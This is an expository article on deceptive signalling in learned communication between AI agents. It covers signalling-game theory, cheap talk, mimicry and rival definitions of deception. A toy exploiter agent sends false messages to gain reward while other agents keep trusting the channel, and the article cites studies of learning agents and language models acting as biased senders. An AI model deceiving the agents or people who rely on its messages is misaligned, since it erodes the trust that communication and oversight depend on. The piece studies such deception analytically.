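# Deceptive signals in learned communication between AI agents: when a mostly honest convention survives exploitation

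## Background: how a signalling convention forms and why it can be exploited

A signalling convention is a shared pattern of sending and responding that gives messages their meaning. One agent, the sender, observes a state of the world and sends a message. Another agent, the receiver, sees only the message and acts on it. Animal alarm calls work this way, as do the flags and lanterns people use as signals. Artificial agents that train together can also settle on a convention without any human deciding what the messages mean. Once a message is usually true, a receiver benefits from acting on it. A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's can then send the same message when it is false and get the same response, at least for a time. Research on deceptive signals concerns how much false signalling can occur before receivers stop responding.

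### The Lewis signalling game

The standard model of a signalling convention is the Lewis signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969) to defend the view that meanings can be conventional. His example, which Planer and Godfrey-Smith retell in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, was Paul Revere's lantern code. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston could see how the British army was coming but could only hang lanterns in the tower. Revere could prepare the defence but saw only the lanterns. One lantern meant an attack by land, and two meant an attack by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, provided both men used it.

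The smallest version of the game, which Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, calls the atomic 2-game, has two equally likely states (s₀ and s₁), two messages (m₀ and m₁) and two acts (a₀ and a₁). Both players earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it does not. The sender's rule assigns a message to each state, and the receiver's rule assigns an act to each message. Three pairs of rules matter most:

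| Pair of rules | Message in s₀ | Message in s₁ | Act on m₀ | Act on m₁ | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling system | m₀ | m₁ | a₀ | a₁ | 1 |
| Reversed signalling system | m₁ | m₀ | a₁ | a₀ | 1 |
| Pooling | m₀ | m₀ | a₀ | a₀ | 0.5 |

Lewis called perfect coordination a "signalling system". In pooling, senders in different states send the same message, so it carries no information about which of those states holds. All three pairs of rules are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its rule alone. The payoffs do not favour one signalling system over its mirror image, so they cannot by themselves explain why m₀ should come to mean s₀.

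Lewis relied on rational players who know a lot about one another. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in 1996 that natural selection can produce the same result in organisms with little or no psychology. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that any process that keeps successful behaviour and drops unsuccessful behaviour, including imitation and individual trial and error, can also produce it.

### How an arbitrary message acquires a meaning

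Evolutionary theorists usually describe selection with the replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. For each strategy i,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

where xᵢ is the share of the population that uses the strategy, fᵢ is what the strategy earns at present, and f̄ is the average over everyone. A strategy that earns more than the average grows, one that earns less shrinks, and a strategy that nobody uses stays at zero.

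Suppose that 60% of senders use m₀ for s₀ and m₁ for s₁, while 40% do the reverse, and that receivers are split in the same proportions. Senders and receivers meet at random. A majority sender earns 1 with the 60% of receivers who share its code and 0 with the rest, so its average payoff is 0.6. A minority sender's is 0.4. The average across all senders is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the majority's share grows at a rate of 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.048. The same arithmetic applies to receivers. By the time both majorities reach 70%, the rate has risen to 0.084, because each side's shift increases the other side's gain from shifting. Eventually everyone uses m₀ for s₀. If the initial 60% had favoured the other code, m₀ would have ended up meaning s₁.

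Escape from pooling is less certain and depends on how often each state occurs. Take a population whose senders choose messages at random and whose receivers ignore them. If two states are equally likely, these receivers earn 0.5. A newcomer who responds to messages also earns 0.5 against the random senders, so a few agents who send and respond to informative messages can persist long enough to benefit from meeting one another. If one state occurs nine times in ten, receivers who ignore messages earn 0.9 by always preparing for that state. The newcomer still earns only 0.5 against the random senders and dies out. Skyrms concludes in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that when states are unequally likely, evolution reaches a signalling system in some cases and pooling in others, with pooling more likely the more unequal the probabilities.

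Reinforcement learning applies the same principle to a single agent. The agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Freeborn describes the simplest version with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls marked m₀ and m₁, and the receiver has one urn for each message, holding balls marked a₀ and a₁. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. The players draw at random, and after a success each adds a ball like the one it drew.

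Suppose that in the first round the state is s₀, the sender draws m₀ and the receiver draws a₀, the right act. The sender's urn for s₀ now holds two m₀ balls out of three, so the chance of drawing m₀ from it rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The receiver's chance of answering m₀ with a₀ also rises to 2/3. The sender's urn for s₁ is unchanged, but in that state m₀ now brings the right act only a third of the time, while m₁ still brings it half the time. A sender who tries both in s₁ will therefore tend to collect more balls for m₁, so a single lucky match has started to fix the meaning of both messages. In *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, Skyrms reports a proof that in this smallest game, with equally likely states, the process converges to a signalling system with probability 1. For more complicated games there were only simulations when Skyrms wrote, though these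 tended to give the same result.

The resemblance between selection and learning is exact in some cases. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a theorem by the economists Börgers and Sarin about an agent that, after an action with payoff u between 0 and 1, raises that action's probability p by αu(1 − p) and scales down the probabilities of the others. As the step size α shrinks towards zero, the agent's probabilities follow the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. The same equation describes how selection changes the share of a population that uses each message. Constant exploration adds a term that acts like mutation and pushes behaviour back towards randomness.

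The theorem covers that learning rule and does not automatically extend to large neural networks. *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025) points out that the replicator equation only redistributes shares among strategies the modeller has listed in advance. The learning agents in that study learned to donate only when no signal comes, a strategy that earlier work on the same begging game had not listed. This matters for deception because the most profitable way to exploit a convention may be one that nobody thought to list.

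### Learned protocols

A learned protocol is a convention that artificial agents acquire through training or simulated evolution rather than from a designer's specification. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) notes that Lewis's signalling system is now also called a communication protocol. In practice, as Garrido-Merchán describes it, a developer gives each agent an extra output that no part of the reward depends on, then feeds it to the other agents as an input at the next step. Before training, the output means nothing. An agent has a reason to use it one way rather than another only because of how the listeners respond.

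When engineers write a protocol, a document fixes what each code means, and anyone can check a message against it. A learned protocol has no such document. The meaning of m₀ comes from when senders send it and how receivers respond, so an outsider has to infer it from the record of use. Because the mirror-image code gives the same payoff, two separate training runs will generally produce incompatible protocols. A run can also end in pooling, where everyone ignores the channel. Garrido-Merchán stresses that such a run has still converged, since pooling is also an equilibrium. The agents have missed a gain, however, which in the two-state game is from 0.5 to 1.

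A learned protocol has no specification, so no rule forbids a false message such as m₀ in state s₁. Senders avoid it because sending it did not increase their reward during training. If an agent with different rewards joins later, or if the rewards change, that reason can disappear while receivers go on responding as before. An exploiter is a sender that gains from false messages because receivers respond to the true ones.

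### Cheap talk and its possible outcomes

The messages so far are what economists call cheap talk, because payoffs depend only on the state and the receiver's act. A costly signal, such as an educational credential, directly affects the sender's own payoff. In the original Lewis game, cheap talk stays honest without enforcement because a false message hurts the sender as much as the receiver. The incentives change if the sender instead earns 1 whenever the receiver chooses a₀, whatever the state, while the receiver still wants to match the state. Their interests still align in s₀, but in s₁ the sender gains by sending m₀, as long as receivers respond with a₀.

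Disagreement of this sort limits what cheap talk can convey. Crawford and Sobel modelled this limit in 1982. In their model, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants an act equal to the state, and the sender wants an act that is higher by a fixed bias b. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of N intervals contains the state, and Garrido-Merchán gives the condition on N as 2bN(N − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.05 permits up to three intervals, and a bias of 0.1 permits up to two. At 0.25 or above there is only one interval, so the message conveys nothing about the state. A channel with more capacity does not change these limits. Senders in this model become vaguer as interests diverge. With two states and two messages, the only way to be vague is pooling, so conflict leads to false messages instead.

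The two-state game can end in full honesty, where each state produces its own message, or in pooling, where both states produce the same message. It can also end in a partly honest convention, where some senders lie but messages are true often enough to be worth heeding. This convention can be stable when receivers respond only some of the time and neither side gains by changing its behaviour, a balance known as a hybrid equilibrium.

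Mutual information puts these outcomes on one scale. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from seeing another, measured in bits. For states S and messages M, Freeborn gives it as

I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)]

with the sum running over every pairing of a state and a message. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers, so a signalling system in the two-state game carries exactly one bit and pooling carries none.

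In a partly honest case, senders in s₀ always send m₀, and senders in s₁ send it a quarter of the time. The lie rate, the probability that a sender sends the signal when it would be false, is therefore 25%. Out of every 1,000 rounds, 500 have a true m₀, 125 a false m₀ and 375 an m₁. The reliability of m₀, the share of sent signals that are true, is 500/625, or 80%. A receiver who sees m₁ gains one bit because the state is then certain. A receiver who sees m₀ gains 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. The average gain, weighted by how often each message arrives, is 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.28, or about 0.55 bits.

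| Lie rate | Reliability of m₀ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.55 bits |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.31 bits |
| 1 | 50% | 0 bits |

At first, a convention loses information much faster than its signals lose reliability. When a signal is still true four times in five, the convention has already lost nearly half the information it could carry.

### The edible mimic

Batesian mimicry in butterflies is a well-studied example of a partly honest convention. The swallowtail *Papilio polytes* is edible, but some of its females have wings that closely resemble those of a toxic butterfly, *Pachliopta aristolochiae*. The wing pattern in effect signals "toxic" to birds, which is true of the toxic species but false of its mimics. The butterflies don't intend to signal anything. Predation selects for the wing patterns that keep them from being eaten, much as reward in training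 reinforces the signals that benefit an agent.

The pattern protects a mimic only because birds have learned from toxic butterflies to avoid it. *Experimental field tests of Batesian mimicry in the swallowtail butterfly Papilio polytes* (Palmer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work in which seven wild-caught birds ate fewer mimics after researchers had fed them the toxic species. Each mimic that a bird eats without harm is evidence that butterflies with the pattern are safe to eat. If an area has 90 toxic butterflies and 10 mimics, 90% of the butterflies with the pattern are toxic, but that falls to half if the number of mimics rises to 90. Mimicry should therefore give less protection as mimics become more common. Brower confirmed this in a classic experiment, reviewed in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026),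 by giving starlings palatable mealworms mixed with mealworms dipped in bitter quinine. Nearly all the palatable mimics survived when they were rare, and their survival rate dropped as their numbers rose.

The same dependence could explain why only some *Papilio polytes* females are mimics. Once the pattern is common enough to bring no net advantage, the two forms do equally well and both persist. Tsurui-Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for frequency-dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*, tested this explanation on five of Japan's Ryukyu Islands. They calculated the share of females that were mimics, and the share of toxic butterflies among toxic butterflies and mimics combined, which is the pattern's reliability. Pairs of islands that differed more on one measure also differed more on the other, with a correlation of about 0.9 whether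 the researchers controlled for distance, genetic relatedness or climate. Five islands make a small sample, but the history of Miyako also supports this explanation. The share of mimics there rose quickly between 1975 and 1989, after the toxic species had established itself on the island.

Direct evidence from wild birds is weaker. Palmer and colleagues put out 1,792 stationary paper butterflies in Singapore, and birds attacked fewer than 2% of them, with no significant difference between types. In a second trial, the replicas had live mealworms for bodies and springy mounts that let them move. Birds attacked 24 of 60 mimics and 34 of 60 non-mimics, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Mimicry may offer little protection in Singapore because true signals are rare there. Palmer and colleagues cite counts of about one toxic butterfly for every 10 to 17 *Papilio polytes*,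 and the theory predicts weak protection at such ratios.

An exploiter in a learned protocol is in much the same position as the mimic. It benefits from false messages only while true ones keep up the response rate, the probability that a receiver acts on the signal. But each false message makes the signal less reliable, which gives receivers less reason to respond. How much deception can a convention contain before receivers do better to ignore the signal? Under what conditions does the convention break down? And how much of this can an observer learn from the messages alone, with no specification to check them against?

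## Writing down the game and measuring common interest

To apply these models to a particular system, an analyst first writes the system down as a game by listing the states the sender can tell apart, how often each one occurs, the messages the sender can send, the acts open to the receiver, and what each party gains or loses from each act in each state. For agents that learn from rewards, these gains and losses are the rewards, so a developer can usually take them from the training code.

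Suppose a scout robot sees whether a site holds ore (s₀) or nothing (s₁) and broadcasts m₀ or m₁. A hauler robot, which cannot see the site, either travels there (a₀) or stays where it is (a₁). The hauler earns 1 for travelling to ore and 1 for staying put when there is none. The scout earns 1 whenever the hauler leaves, because the two robots then stop competing for the same charging point. With the scout's payoff first, the game looks like this:

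| | Hauler travels (a₀) | Hauler stays (a₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Ore (s₀) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| No ore (s₁) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

This is the two-state game from section 1, with a sender that always wants a₀. The two parties' best acts differ only in the row for s₁, where there is no ore, so the scout has a motive to mislead only in that state.

Some systems need a different table. If sending a message uses up limited bandwidth, or a turn in which the sender could have moved, Garrido-Merchán would class it as a costly signal, and the payoffs should include that loss. The table also assumes that the sender knows something the receiver does not. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) point out in *Communication and Common Interest* that when neither side has private information, messages serve to coordinate the agents' acts, which requires another kind of model.

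Disagreement over acts does not always lead to false messages. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives an example with three equally likely states and three acts. The sender's payoff again comes first:

| | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| S₂ | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| S₃ | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Both parties want A₂ in S₃. In S₁ and S₂ the sender wants A₃, while the receiver would do slightly better with A₁ in S₁ and A₂ in S₂. In equilibrium the sender uses one message for both S₁ and S₂, and another for S₃. A receiver that cannot tell S₁ from S₂ earns 8 from A₃ but only 5 on average from A₁ or A₂, so it chooses A₃. The sender then gets 10, instead of the 2 it would get if the receiver could tell the two states apart.

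### A sender with a constant bias

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a biased sender's equilibrium messages always leave out distinctions in this way. In the standard version of their model, outlined in section 1, the state t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver's payoff from an act a is −(a − t)², and the sender's is −(a − t − b)², where b is the sender's bias. An adviser who always favours slightly more military spending than the president does has this kind of bias.

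Exact reporting cannot be an equilibrium. If the receiver believed every report, a sender that saw 0.5 would report 0.5 + b and get the act it wanted. The receiver would then have reason to discount the reports.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives what can survive. Suppose the sender reveals only whether the state is below or above some boundary t₁. After "low", the receiver's best act is the midpoint of the lower interval, t₁/2. After "high", it is the midpoint of the upper one, (t₁ + 1)/2. A sender exactly at the boundary must find these two acts equally good, or senders just to one side of it would switch messages. Because a miss costs the same in either direction, the act this sender wants most, t₁ + b, must lie halfway between the two:

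t₁ + b = ½ [t₁/2 + (t₁ + 1)/2]

Solving this gives t₁ = ½ − 2b. With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the receiver answers "low" with 0.15 and "high" with 0.65. A sender that sees 0.25 wants an act of 0.35. An honest "low" falls short of that by 0.20, but the upper interval is wide enough that a false "high" would overshoot it by 0.30, so the sender stays honest.

With more intervals, the same reasoning applies at every boundary, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length ℓ, the lengths of N intervals add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1, which is the condition given in section 1. With a bias of 0.1, a third interval does not fit, because the lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8 add up to 3ℓ + 1.2, which is more than 1.

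Even with only two intervals, the message carries about 0.88 bits and reduces the receiver's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. The sender's average loss also falls, from 0.093 to 0.041. When a bias permits several equilibria, the one with the most intervals is best for both parties.

### A measure for other games

One number can describe the conflict in Crawford and Sobel's model because states and acts lie on the same line and the parties always disagree by the same amount. Few multi-agent systems are so tidy. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, use a measure called C, which compares how the two parties rank the acts in each state. For each state, they count the pairs of acts that sender and receiver rank in opposite orders, a count that statisticians call the Kendall tau distance. They then average the counts, weighting each state by its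 probability, to get τ. For a game with n acts,

C = 1 − 2τ / [n(n − 1)]

C is 1 if the two rankings match in every state and 0 if they are reversed in every state. In the three-state game above, the sender ranks the acts A₃, A₁, A₂ in S₁ and the receiver ranks them A₁, A₃, A₂, so they disagree about one pair. They also disagree about one pair in S₂ and none in S₃, so τ is 2/3 and C is about 0.78. The ore game has only one pair of acts, and the robots disagree about it in one of two equally likely states, so C is 0.5.

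Because C uses only rankings, it works even when the two agents' rewards are on different scales, but it ignores how much is at stake. In S₁ of the three-state game, the sender loses 8 points if the receiver gets its preferred act, while the receiver loses only 2 if the sender gets its own. Swapping those losses would leave C unchanged. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith also tried giving extra weight to agreement about the best act, but that version predicted communication less well.

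The ore game shows another weakness of C, which is 0.5 here even though no equilibrium makes the hauler's act depend on the state. If the hauler travelled more often after m₀ than after m₁, the scout would send m₀ whatever it saw, and m₀ would stop carrying information. A partly honest convention between these robots would need something missing from the table, such as a small payoff loss for signalling or other scouts with no motive to lie.

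C does not capture this because it compares the two agents within each state, not one agent's preferences across states. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore measure a second property, contingency of payoff, which is high for an agent if the acts that are good in one state are bad in another. A receiver whose best act never changes has no use for messages. A sender with very low contingency can still communicate in some games with three acts, where a middle act can serve as a compromise, but the ore game has only two acts and so allows no compromise.

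### How well common interest predicts communication

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated games at random to test whether C predicts communication. Each game had three equally likely states, three messages and three acts, with payoffs between 0 and 99. C has ten possible values in games of this size, and they sampled 1,500 games at each value. They then used an algorithm to search each game for a Nash equilibrium in which the receiver's acts carried some information about the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C. The algorithm can miss equilibria, so the shares may be too low.

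Because an equilibrium can exist without any population reaching it, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) simulated evolution in random games of the same kind. A sender's strategy assigns one of three messages to each of three states, so there are 27 sender strategies, and receivers also have 27. Senders and receivers formed separate populations, and the share of each strategy changed according to the replicator dynamics. They ran each game from 1,000 random starting mixtures, for a total of 15 million runs.

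At the end of each run, they calculated the mutual information between states and acts. Section 1's examples used states and messages, but that measure would include information that receivers ignore. If a sender reports the state perfectly and the receivers ignore the messages, the messages still carry full information about the state, but the acts carry none.

The share of runs that ended with communication rose at every step in C, from very few at 0 to the great majority at 1. Communication never evolved in 165 of the games at C = 1, and in all 165 the same act was best in every state. Across the ten values of C, the share of runs that reached communication had a correlation of 0.999 with the share of games in which the earlier search found an informative equilibrium.

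That correlation compares two methods, so it does not show how closely C tracks the amount of information. A run counted as communication if its acts carried more than 0.001 bits, whereas a perfect signalling system would carry 1.58 bits. C is therefore a good guide to whether any information gets through, but a weaker one to how much. In the earlier study, one game with high C had an equilibrium that carried only 0.03 bits, while some games with very low C carried far more.

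### Information without common interest

Even at C = 0, where the two parties rank the acts in opposite orders in every state, a few games have informative equilibria. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed this one, with three equally likely states and the sender's payoff first:

| | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| S₂ | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| S₃ | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

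In equilibrium, the sender sends M₁ in S₁, M₂ in S₃, and either message with equal probability in S₂. The receiver answers M₁ with A₁. It answers M₂ with A₂ two-thirds of the time and A₃ one-third of the time.

The receiver could try to exploit M₁ by choosing A₃, which earns it 6 in S₁. But one M₁ in three comes from S₂, where A₃ earns it nothing, so A₃ would average 4, less than the 4.67 it averages from A₁. After M₂, all three acts earn the receiver 2, so it has no reason to change its mixture. The sender can't gain by switching messages either. In S₁ it earns 5 from M₁ and would average 4 from M₂, while in S₂ and S₃ both messages earn it 2. The acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, because the sender's ambiguity keeps the receiver from exploiting what it learns.

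This balance is fragile because the receiver could also answer M₂ with A₁ and lose nothing, and its acts would then carry no information. C = 0 overstates the conflict in this game, because A₁ in S₁ gives both parties nearly their best payoff. In a constant-sum game, any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, and Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that informative equilibria exist in those games.

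In the evolutionary simulations, no run at C = 0 settled into an informative equilibrium, and the lowest value of C at which any run did was 0.22. The few runs at C = 0 that sustained communication mostly cycled. In one of these games, senders always used M₁ in S₃ and sometimes used it in S₂. When they seldom used it in S₂, M₁ was a reliable sign of S₃, and receivers moved towards A₂, which was their best act in S₃ and the senders' worst. But A₂ was the senders' best act in S₂, so more of them began sending M₁ there. M₁ then became a less reliable sign of S₃, and receivers moved back to A₁. Throughout the cycle, the acts carried between 0.67 and 0.69 bits of information. Senders never used M₁ in S₁, so receivers who saw it could always rule out S₁.

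Martínez and Godfrey-Smith report communication in 10,000 of 500,000 runs at C = 0, although the design they describe implies 1.5 million such runs. Either way, communication occurred in at most 2% of runs, and it disappeared when they gave each strategy a 0.5% chance of mutating into another. Constant exploration acts like mutation, so these results give little reason to expect lasting communication between learning agents whose preferences are completely opposed.

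### A test with learning agents

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) tested how conflicting interests affect agents trained with standard reinforcement learning. Until then, machine-learning researchers had reported only failures when competing agents had to learn to communicate this way. The paper also covers negotiation with binding messages, but its main experiment is a game with a biased sender.

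The game takes place on a circle. The sender sends a message, and the receiver responds by choosing a point. Each agent has its own target, and its loss is the angle between that target and the chosen point. The bias is the fixed angle between the two targets. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried seven biases from 0° to 180° and trained five pairs of agents at each. A receiver that learns nothing from the messages will miss either target by 90° on average, so the researchers compared the agents' combined losses with a baseline of 90° each. Information transfer fell as the bias rose and was negligible from 120° upwards.

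Geometry helps explain why communication failed at about that point. If the sender reveals the state and the receiver goes straight to its own target, the sender's loss equals the bias. The sender then does better than it would without communication if the bias is below 90°, and worse if it is above. Even above 90°, a compromise could benefit both agents. At a bias of 120°, for example, a point halfway between the targets gives each agent a loss of only 60°. In a fairer version of the game with continuous messages, agents did do better at 120° and 150°. The point at which communication failed therefore depended on the set-up as well as on the conflict of interest.

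The sum of the two agents' losses also doesn't show how the loss is divided between them. Every point on the shorter arc between the two targets gives the same total, whether it is a fair compromise or one agent's exact target. Squaring each loss before adding gives an uneven split a higher total than an even one. Noukhovitch and colleagues used a squared measure to help distinguish communication from manipulation in their trials with continuous messages.

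They did not work out the game's equilibria, so their results cannot show whether the agents communicated as much as their incentives allowed. Crawford and Sobel's interval equilibria cannot exist on a circle, because each interval would have to be longer than the one before it, and on a circle the first interval follows the last. The agents that communicated despite a bias must therefore have been using a strategy other than an interval equilibrium.

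Later studies have confirmed that communication declines as bias grows. Condorelli and Furlan found this in simulations where both parties in Crawford and Sobel's game learned by reinforcement, according to *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own experiments, communication also declined when language models acted as senders, although at every positive bias tested the models revealed much more than a sender would in the most informative equilibrium.

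The limit on intervals applies to equilibria, which learning agents need not reach, so it is not the hard limit on every architecture that Garrido-Merchán describes. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) proved that above a small bias, senders trained by a standard method called Q-learning do not settle on any of the model's equilibria. In simulations, their shifting messages were more informative than the best equilibrium. With a bias of 0.1, then, a stable message can distinguish at most two intervals, but a learned protocol may convey more while it keeps changing.

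## Deciding which messages are deceptive

If a hauler receives m₀ and finds an empty site, the scout did not necessarily deceive it. The scout's sensor may have failed, the scout may have been trying out random messages during training, or m₀ may have meant only "probably ore". To measure how much deception a convention contains, an analyst needs a test that distinguishes deception from these other explanations.

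Suppose that three out of four scouts now earn 1 when the hauler acts correctly, so they send m₀ for ore and m₁ for an empty site. The fourth is an exploiter that still earns 1 whenever the hauler leaves, so it sends m₀ everywhere. The lie rate is therefore 25%, and because half of all sites have ore, m₀ is 80% reliable, as in section 1. The hauler cannot tell the scouts apart and travels whenever it receives m₀.

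An exploiter now sends m₀ from an empty site, which lowers the hauler's probability that the site is empty from 0.5 to 0.2. Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* gives Skyrms's formula for the information a message carries about a state. Here it comes to log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5, or about −1.32 bits. The average m₀ still gives the hauler about 0.28 bits of information, so any deception lies in the single false message.

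### Why intention is a poor criterion

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, find this definition too narrow. A large bet in poker can deceive an opponent without producing an outright belief, if it creates enough doubt to make the opponent fold. The definition also excludes the many senders that have no intentions, such as the mimic butterflies in section 1.

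Simple learned senders have no intentions either. In section 1's urn model, a sender that gains from sending m₀ in s₁ will keep misleading receivers, although nothing in its urns corresponds to a plan. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) wanted the theory to cover senders for which "no plausible account of mental life is available".

The traditional definition requires intention in order to exclude accidents. Most researchers on animal deception instead require that the signal benefit the sender. Selection or learning reinforces a misleading signal that benefits its sender, so its recurrence is no accident. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) describes experiments in which capuchin monkeys gave predator alarms near platforms baited with banana. Nearly all the callers were subordinate monkeys trying to steal food from dominant ones. The dominant monkeys fled about 40% of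 the time, and when they did, the caller got more food about 70% of the time. Trial and error could sustain such calls whether or not the monkeys understood why they worked. In a training run, the analyst can read the sender's benefit directly from the rewards.

### Skyrms: misleading signals that pay

Fallis and Lewis quote Skyrms's definition of deception from the 2010 edition of *Signals*. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if senders use it systematically and benefit from it at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures both the benefit and the expense against what each party would have earned if the receiver had known the true state.

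The exploiter's m₀ meets every condition. Exploiters send it from every empty site, where it lowers the probability of the true state from 0.5 to 0.2. The scout then earns 1 instead of 0, and the hauler earns 0 instead of 1. *Altruistic Deception* (Birch, 2019) reports that Skyrms did not think the receiver's loss mattered much and suggested calling cases without it "weak" deception.

With more than two states, the definition can count accurate evidence as misinformation. Fallis and Lewis imagine a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's test you have received misinformation, even though you have only ruled out a wrong answer.

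The same shift occurs in section 2's three-state game, where the sender uses one message for both S₁ and S₂. Skyrms classes that message as deceptive in S₂ because it raises the probability of S₁, earns the sender 10 instead of 2 and leaves the receiver with 8 instead of 10. Fallis and Lewis reply that the sender has only withheld information. Skyrms had also used a variant of this game, in which every message works this way, to argue against Kant that universal deception could be stable, but if Fallis and Lewis are right, that variant contains no deception.

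They also object to Skyrms's measure of benefit, using this game with two equally likely states and the sender's payoff first:

| | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| S₂ | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

In S₁ the sender uses M₁ three-quarters of the time and M₃ otherwise. In S₂ it uses M₁ and M₂ three-eighths of the time each, and M₃ the remaining quarter. The receiver's best replies are A₁ to M₁, A₂ to M₂ and A₃ to M₃. In S₂, M₁ is deceptive by Skyrms's definition, because it lowers the probability of the true state from 1/2 to 1/3 and earns the sender 4, when the sender would get 0 if the receiver were fully informed. But the sender would have earned 12 with M₃, which carries no information. The sender's average payoff in S₂ is 4.5, more than M₁ earns, so M₁ becomes rarer there under the replicator dynamics. The false message may therefore be a mistake that learning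 is already removing, and such mistakes are likely in a training run while senders are still exploring.

The measure can also miss real cases of deception. In another of their games, the sender has only two messages for three states. A false message earns the sender 5 and the honest one earns 2, so the false one spreads. But the sender would have earned 10 if the receiver had known the truth, so it does not "benefit" in Skyrms's sense.

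### Fallis and Lewis: a loss of accuracy

Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's general idea but change the details. On their view, a signal is deceptive if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall and the sender benefits in a way that explains why the signal recurs. The signal might recur because it belongs to an equilibrium or because selection is making it more common. They drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, because the receiver's loss does not explain why anyone sends the signal and because requiring it would exclude white lies. In Birch's animal example, young pied babblers, a species of bird, associate a purring call with food, and adults sometimes lead them away from a predator by making the call when there is no food.

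There is no agreed measure of accuracy. The logarithmic measure depends only on the probability of the true state, while the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every state. With two states, both measures give the same verdict, because any probability the true state loses goes to the false one. The exploiter's m₀ reduces the hauler's accuracy by 1.32 bits on the logarithmic measure and raises the Brier score from 0.5 to 1.28. The exploiter would earn nothing from m₁, so learning reinforces m₀, and the message is deceptive.

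On this account, a lie misleads most when lies are rare. If scouts sent m₀ from only 5% of empty sites, the hauler would lose 3.39 bits to each false m₀. At 50% the loss would be 0.58 bits, and at 100% (pooling) it would be zero.

This implies, awkwardly, that some mimicry is not deceptive. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that approach. Once the males have adapted, a flash indicates that either a mate or a predator is present, without changing the odds between the two. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that the flash was then sneaky but not deceptive. They changed their minds in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), where they argue that a new account of what signals mean explains how mimicry misleads its victims. The ore case does not depend on that revision. Honest scouts at empty sites send m₁, so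 m₀ raises the probability of ore even for a hauler that knows the lie rate.

### Godfrey-Smith: signals that would undermine the convention

In a 2011 review of Skyrms's book, Godfrey-Smith proposed a test for deception based on stability. Some uses of a signal help to maintain a convention, and the deceptive uses are those that, "if more common, would undermine it". Fallis and Lewis make this precise by imagining that the sender uses a message more and more often in a given state. If the receiver would eventually do better by changing its response to the message, that use is non-maintaining.

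Whether the exploiter's m₀ counts as deceptive depends on the stakes. If every scout sent m₀ from every empty site, the hauler would earn 0.5 on average whether it travelled or stayed. It would have no reason to heed m₀ but no better response either, so m₀ is not deceptive on the strict version of the test. If a wasted trip reduced the hauler's payoff even slightly more than a missed one, staying would be the better response and m₀ would count as deceptive. Yet that small change in payoffs would not affect how far this particular message misled the hauler.

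Fallis and Lewis also argue that the test can give the wrong answer. In the three-state game, the sender could use M₁ in S₁ and M₂ in S₂ with probability 7/9 each, swap the two messages otherwise, and always use M₃ in S₃. The receiver's best reply to both M₁ and M₂ is then A₃, which earns 8, more than the 7.8 it would average by acting on the likelier state.

In S₂, M₁ is misleading because it lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9. But even if the sender always sent M₁ in S₂, A₃ would still be the receiver's best reply to it. Although M₂ is informative in S₂, if the sender used it there more than 8/9 of the time, the receiver would switch to A₂ and the sender's payoff in S₂ would drop from 10 to 2. Godfrey-Smith's test therefore classifies the informative message, M₂, as deceptive, but not the misleading one, M₁.

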